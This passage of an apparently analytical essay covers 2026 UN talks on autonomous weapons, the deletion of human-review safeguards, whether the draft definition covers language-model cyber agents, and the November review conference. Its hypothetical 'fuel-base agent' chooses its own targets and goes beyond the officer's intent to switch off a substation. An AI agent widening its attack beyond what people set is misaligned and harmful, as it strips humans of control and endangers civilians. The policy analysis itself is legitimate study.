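Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The Washington Post named them as the United States and Russia. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on controlling AI weapons"; 谭, Xinhua, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings, which rest on documents and three people familiar with the talks. On the last day, in a closed meeting with the UN cameras off, each of the two countries had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations.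 Smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Both the Xinhua article and *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) report that one of the deleted passages would have required humans to review targets selected by AI.

The American delegate gave a milder explanation at the preparatory meeting, saying that the group had run out of time on some issues, including when states should review modified systems. The two accounts could both be true, since a delegation can use up the time by reopening text.

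Some of the deleted safeguards resemble provisions in the US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update that directive within 90 days. According to 谭, the government had not published a new version by late September. The United States may have been unwilling to accept rules internationally that it was about to change at home, though it has not said so.

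The most important omission for the fuel-base agent is probably the limit on changing mission parameters. The December draft would have had states ensure that a weapon could not significantly change them without human intervention, including through learning while in use. An agent could still have chosen its own route into the network, but deciding by itself to attack the region's power supply instead of the base's pumps would have broken the limit. Traceability also matters because it would help investigators find out who launched an agent.

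The omissions do not make any unlawful conduct lawful. The report is not binding, and Panama stated for the record that nobody may interpret it in a way that conflicts with existing obligations, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. An officer who releases an agent whose effects nobody can limit is in the same legal position as before September. But states lost a chance to have the major military powers confirm the rule for autonomous weapons in particular.

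### Does the definition cover agents that act only through networks?

The talks have paid little attention to cyber agents. The 2019 principles mention cybersecurity only as a way to protect weapons from hackers. Liivoja and Väljataga noted this gap in the talks in 2021, and little appears to have changed since. Neither France nor the United States, whose directive excludes cyber systems, included cyber operations when they listed the experts' unfinished work in September.

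The definition is less restrictive than this history suggests. In the December draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of "one or more weapons" and other technology that work together as a "functionally integrated" whole. The system must be able to identify a target, select it and "engage" it while no human operator intervenes in any of these tasks. The definition does not require the parts to be in one place or the system to have a body, so an agent spread over several rented servers could be functionally integrated.

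The fuel-base agent clearly meets the condition about human intervention, because nobody approves its steps. The officer's choice of target does not change this, since under the draft a system can qualify even if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The draft also includes systems that people can use without killing anyone, for example to damage or destroy objects, so the word "lethal" does not exclude the agent.

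It is less clear whether the agent combines "one or more weapons" with other components. If software can be a means of warfare, as the Tallinn experts thought, the malicious code could be the weapon. The draft does not define "engage" either. If the agent makes the pumps overheat until they break, it has damaged objects and looks much like a weapon engaging a target. If it only switches them off for two days, the answer may depend on whether a loss of function is enough for an attack, which has long been disputed.

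On the experts' last day, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the final definition depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for or its main function. The experts had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them.

This makes sense for a drone, which remains dangerous even if its maker advertises it for surveillance. It is awkward for language-model agents, whose abilities depend on the tools people connect to them. With different tools, the same model can book hotels or break into a network. If capability alone were decisive, many office assistants might be autonomous weapons. Requiring the system to include a weapon avoids this result, provided that lawyers assess the agent together with its tools and not the model by itself. A hotel-booking agent without attack tools would then be outside the definition, and the fuel-base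 agent might be inside it.

The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. Giving a system only a category of targets, within which it decides what to attack, does not take it outside the definition. The fuel base case is hard to classify. The officer identified a particular base, which resembles identifying a particular formation, but did not know what machines were on the base's network, and the agent chose among them.

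The second description seems to fit better, especially once the agent goes beyond the base and switches off a substation the officer never had in mind. Saito and colleagues' five levels raise a similar difficulty, because a definition written for vehicles and formations leaves it unclear how large a "group" of computers can be.

The definition could therefore cover some network agents, but there is little basis for saying that states have agreed to this. Diplomats have negotiated the text for years with drones in mind and have hardly mentioned software, which suggests that they did not mean it to cover these agents. A future protocol could settle the matter in one sentence, but it would also need to adapt some of the proposed limits. "A defined perimeter", for example, means little for a program that moves between countries in seconds. A list of networks that the agent may enter would be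 a closer equivalent.

The general rules on attacks apply whatever technology an army uses, so they would still cover cyber agents if states left them out of the talks on autonomous weapons. But states discuss cyber operations in separate UN talks, where autonomous weapons are not the main subject either. In each set of talks, states could easily treat autonomous cyber weapons as a matter for the other.

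### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' report, and there were two main proposals beforehand. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that on 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

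On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution at the UN in New York. Løvold describes the vote as evidence of broad political support for international controls on AI weapons. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states. But the Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block it, while a single state can block a decision in the CCW.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold favours a treaty and writes with some anger, but the account of successive drafts is specific and fits the other reports. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed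 text.

On Friday the discussion moved to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one element after another. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

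The conference ended early on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays The Guardian's report. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the expert group has a mandate to do this in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will decide.

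Reports differ on who was to blame. Jurist and Løvold name both the United States and Russia, while The Guardian concentrates on Russia. Timing may partly explain the difference, since the United States had argued for voluntary norms all along, but it was Russia that refused the compromise on the last night.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems from the headlines. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But the General Assembly had specified a convention from the start. The CCW's new mandate contains no such commitment, so any of the 128 parties can block the text in 2028, or agree to the text and then refuse to make it binding.

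The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussions. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are reasonable. The new mandate is at least to produce an instrument, whereas the previous one was to formulate elements. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

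Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the current talks. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Willing states negotiated strong treaties this way on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined them. South Africa, which wants negotiations, and South Korea both warned in September against splitting the discussion between several forums. A treaty without the major military powers would not bind the states with the most capable cyber forces, though it could still influence what companies are willing to build for them.
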